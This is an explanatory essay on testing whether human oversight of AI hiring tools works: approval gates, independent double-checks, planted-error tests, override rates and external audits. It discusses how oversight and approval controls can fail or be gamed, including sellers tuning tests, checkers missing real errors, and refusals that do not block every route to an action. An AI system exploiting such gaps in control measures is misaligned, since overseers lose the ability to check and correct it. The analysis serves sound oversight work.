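A safeguard that works against one mistake may not work against another. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A tool therefore warns the hiring manager of poor audio and transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups. Because the example specifies the error, anyone could test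 the safeguard with a muffled recording. Writing the arrangement down also revealed that the two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other.

An approval gate that works in a demonstration may still fail elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that write software, recommends following a proposed action from approval to its lasting effect. The tester checks whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a refusal blocks every path to the action, and whether a changed proposal needs new approval. An approval queue that the author had designed to reserve certain decisions for humans failed this audit. For CV screening, a tester should also try the administrator's settings and the link to the email system, since a rejection could go out through either.

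An approval can also go out of date. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that logs describe past events and do not authorise the next action. In its design, the software checks for a valid approval before acting and ties each approval to the evidence behind it. If an applicant uploaded a corrected CV after a recruiter approved the rejection, a tool built this way could require a new approval.

### What two confirmations prove

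Suppose the seller says the CV-screening tool releases no output without two recorded confirmations. The tool's design alone can prove this, because the claim doesn't depend on how alert the recruiters are. A tester can try to release a rejection with no confirmation, with one, or with two from the same account, and an engineer can check the code for other routes. If every attempt fails and the engineer finds no other route, the claim holds for that version and those settings.

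Inspecting the software cannot prove a seller's claim that two people exercised judgement on each application. It can show only that two accounts confirmed the result, and one person could have used both if colleagues share passwords. Even if two people did confirm it, the second may simply have trusted the first.

Hospitals have the same problem when two nurses must check a medicine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that even where nurses were observed doing more than 90% of the required double-checks, only about 1% were fully independent. In most cases, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's units where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The researchers considered the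 second check "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

Design can make the two judgements more independent. The EDPS paper on human oversight distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews another's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A tool can enforce a parallel check by hiding the first recruiter's answer from the second, and an inspector can verify that it does. But both recruiters may still see the same AI score, and both can click without reading.

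The record may sometimes satisfy the law anyway, as the AI Act's preamble suggests for biometric matches. But the nursing evidence gives an employer good reason to ask for more than the record, even if an authority does not.

### One log, two kinds of review

Take an employer whose tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 300 are wrong. The employer can have recruiters spend 20 seconds or three minutes on each. These are invented figures, including the shares of errors caught:

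| | 20 seconds each | 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per month | About 56 hours | 500 hours |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 210 |
| Errors that pass | 240 | 90 |
| Human approval in the log | 100% | 100% |

The slower review takes 444 more hours and catches 150 more errors, or about three hours of work for each additional error. If a full-time recruiter works 140 hours a month, the fast review takes less than half of one person's time, and the slow one needs between three and four people. The employer therefore has a strong reason to choose the fast review. The approval figure would not show which review the employer chose, but time stamps might if somebody examined them.

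The provider could also improve the tool. If it halved the errors to 150 and recruiters still caught 20%, 120 would pass with no extra review time, close to the 90 that pass under the slow review. However, recruiters might catch a smaller share once errors became rarer.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found something close to the fast review among real employers. Most employers in its *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates.

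In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate. An average detection rate for all applicants could hide this pattern, so an employer should also report the rate for low scorers separately.

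### From checklists to experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments on the effectiveness of oversight.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has been adequately trained on the system's capacities and limitations, and whether there is a stop button. In their recruitment checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask whether the design keeps a human in control of individual decisions and what level of AI literacy overseers need.

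Checklists are quick and cheap, and auditors already use them for other products. They work well for things that are either present or absent, such as a stop button. But a firm can tick every item without reducing any risk. The list also has no obvious stopping point, because an auditor could add items on reviewers' skills or maximum shift length, each at any level of detail. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit.

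In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. A provider could also compare designs, for instance by giving different groups of recruiters different explanations of the same scores. Unlike a checklist, these experiments produce evidence of whether oversight works.

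Such studies are also expensive, because firms would need people who know how to design and interpret them, for example from psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and a software update or a change of staff could make them outdated. A single study rarely settles which design is best, so standards might have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

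Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a firm can always argue in hindsight that its arrangement was the best possible. A firm can make its claim more believable by writing down before the test which result would count as a failure.

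Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This would not help with the fast review in the invented example, where the employer could train its recruiters, warn them about automation bias, give them a stop button, and get a clear checklist result while 240 errors passed. It would be better to choose the test to fit the claim. A checklist and some attempts to defeat the software are enough for a claim about structure, but a claim about judgement needs some measurement of people, which can be much smaller than a full experiment.

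### Planting errors

An employer can add to recruiters' normal work fictitious applications for which the tool's recommendation is wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch. If it adds 200 and recruiters who spend 20 seconds on each file catch 40, the detection rate is 20%.

Because 200 is only a sample, the true rate is uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate that uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, about 220 to 255 of the month's 300 real errors are passing.

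If recruiters who spend three minutes catch 140 of the 200, their rate is 70%, with an interval of about 63% to 76%. The two intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The approval rate in the log would still be 100% for both groups. Reviewing the additional files takes about one hour at 20 seconds each and ten hours at three minutes each, so most of the work is likely to be in preparing them. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent. If the employer has only four recruiters and one is much worse than the rest, the real uncertainty is greater.

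Airports already test their security officers with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer finds it. At many airports, under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At the European airport they studied, officers found an average of 88% of the inserted images.

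The ICO's *Human review* guidance suggests testing people who review AI decisions through "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives them deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

### Why override rates are not enough

Override rates can establish the minimum number of errors that recruiters let through. If the tool made 300 errors and recruiters overrode 60 recommendations, at least 240 errors passed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes conditions for effective human review, states that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". This reasoning works only if somebody has independently counted the tool's errors.

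*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, distinguishes between an overseer's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell flawed work from sound work, and its threshold for rejecting work. An override rate depends on both. The standard formula for sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors the overseer catches, F is the share of correct outputs it wrongly rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution.

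Suppose, again with invented figures, that one recruiter catches 50% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct recommendations, while another catches 75% and wrongly reverses 17%. Both have a d′ of about 1.6, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong recommendations, but the second is more suspicious. In a month with 300 wrong and 9,700 correct recommendations, the second recruiter would override about three times as many as the first, catching 75 more errors but wrongly reversing over 1,100 more correct recommendations.

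Override rates also depend on what reviewers see and which cases they examine. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) notes that experts who see a low quality score beside an output may override it for that reason. High-stakes cases may also have more overrides simply because experts look more carefully. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for corrections, the time reviewers spend and their training, and combining the figures with reviews of individual cases. Reading a few dozen of a recruiter's recorded reasons for corrections might quickly show whether the recruiter reads the CVs.

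### How planted tests can mislead or cause harm

A recruiter who reversed every recommendation would catch all 200 planted errors. A fair test therefore also includes correct recommendations, and its results include how many of these the recruiter wrongly reversed.

The choice of test errors matters just as much. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers an AI had drawn from databases. Rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the four kinds they covered, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of theirs. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had actually produced. The checkers were software, but a seller who tests recruiters with invented errors could get an equally flattering result. A more credible test would use mistakes the tool has made in practice, chosen by someone who does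 not work for the seller.

Reviewers may also recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate 600 of the combined images. After correcting for how they had selected the images, the researchers estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Officers could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Recruiters could likewise learn to spot the fictitious CVs if these listed employers that don't exist.

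Planting errors to measure people's work also changes that work. In the invented example, 200 planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations from 3% to about 5%, and people find things more easily when those things are more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays known to contain one and gave feedback after each.

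When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters, how much the added displays helped them find each letter depended on how often it appeared in those displays. Eye tracking suggested that people looked towards shapes resembling the frequently planted letter but did not search more of the display. If recruiters react similarly, planting errors about foreign degrees would make them better at noticing those errors but might not help them notice others. An employer that plants errors for only one month a year may also measure a higher detection rate than its recruiters achieve in the other eleven.

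A planted error must never harm a real applicant. If an employer altered the recommendation for a real person and the recruiter missed the error, the test would cause the kind of wrongful rejection it was meant to detect. Fictitious applicants avoid this, as long as the software removes them before they take an interview place.

Hospitals can avoid the risk by testing staff in a simulation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards, but completed a median of only one of seven double-check items. Participants in a simulation know they are being tested and have no backlog of real work, so they may perform better than they usually do.

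Secret tests also affect recruiters' interests, because they are a form of workplace monitoring, to which labour and data protection law may apply. An employer could tell recruiters that it plants errors without telling them which files contain them. It should also be slow to punish individuals for low scores. A recruiter who catches two of ten planted errors has a detection rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%. That is too wide to show that this person is worse than a colleague who caught four.

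### Outside checks and bad results

A detection rate in a brochure is weak evidence if nobody else can reproduce it. To repeat the test, an outsider would need to know the tool's version and settings, how the tester chose the errors, who the reviewers were and how long they had for each file. The outsider should also be able to test with errors the seller has not seen. A sharp drop in the detection rate would then suggest that the seller had designed the product, or trained the reviewers, for the original test.

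The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover how much staff rely on the system, whether they have enough time and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system. It also describes Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of their human oversight tests. Publication would let buyers compare products, but it could also tempt sellers to plant easier errors in the tests unless an independent body supplied the errors.

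Before running the test, the employer should decide what it will do about a bad result. The ICO advises organisations to document their target accuracy and acceptable tolerance and to report test results to senior management. It also suggests having a fallback, such as manual review while developers fix the system. The employer could decide to reduce caseloads and test again within a month if the detection rate falls below 60%. If the rate falls below 40%, it could stop using the tool for rejections until the problem is solved. It would also need to name the person who makes that decision and give them the power to carry it out.

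*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends drills in which staff halt the system and record how long it takes. A stop button that works within seconds on a test system may take an hour to use on a busy day if nobody on duty has permission to press it.
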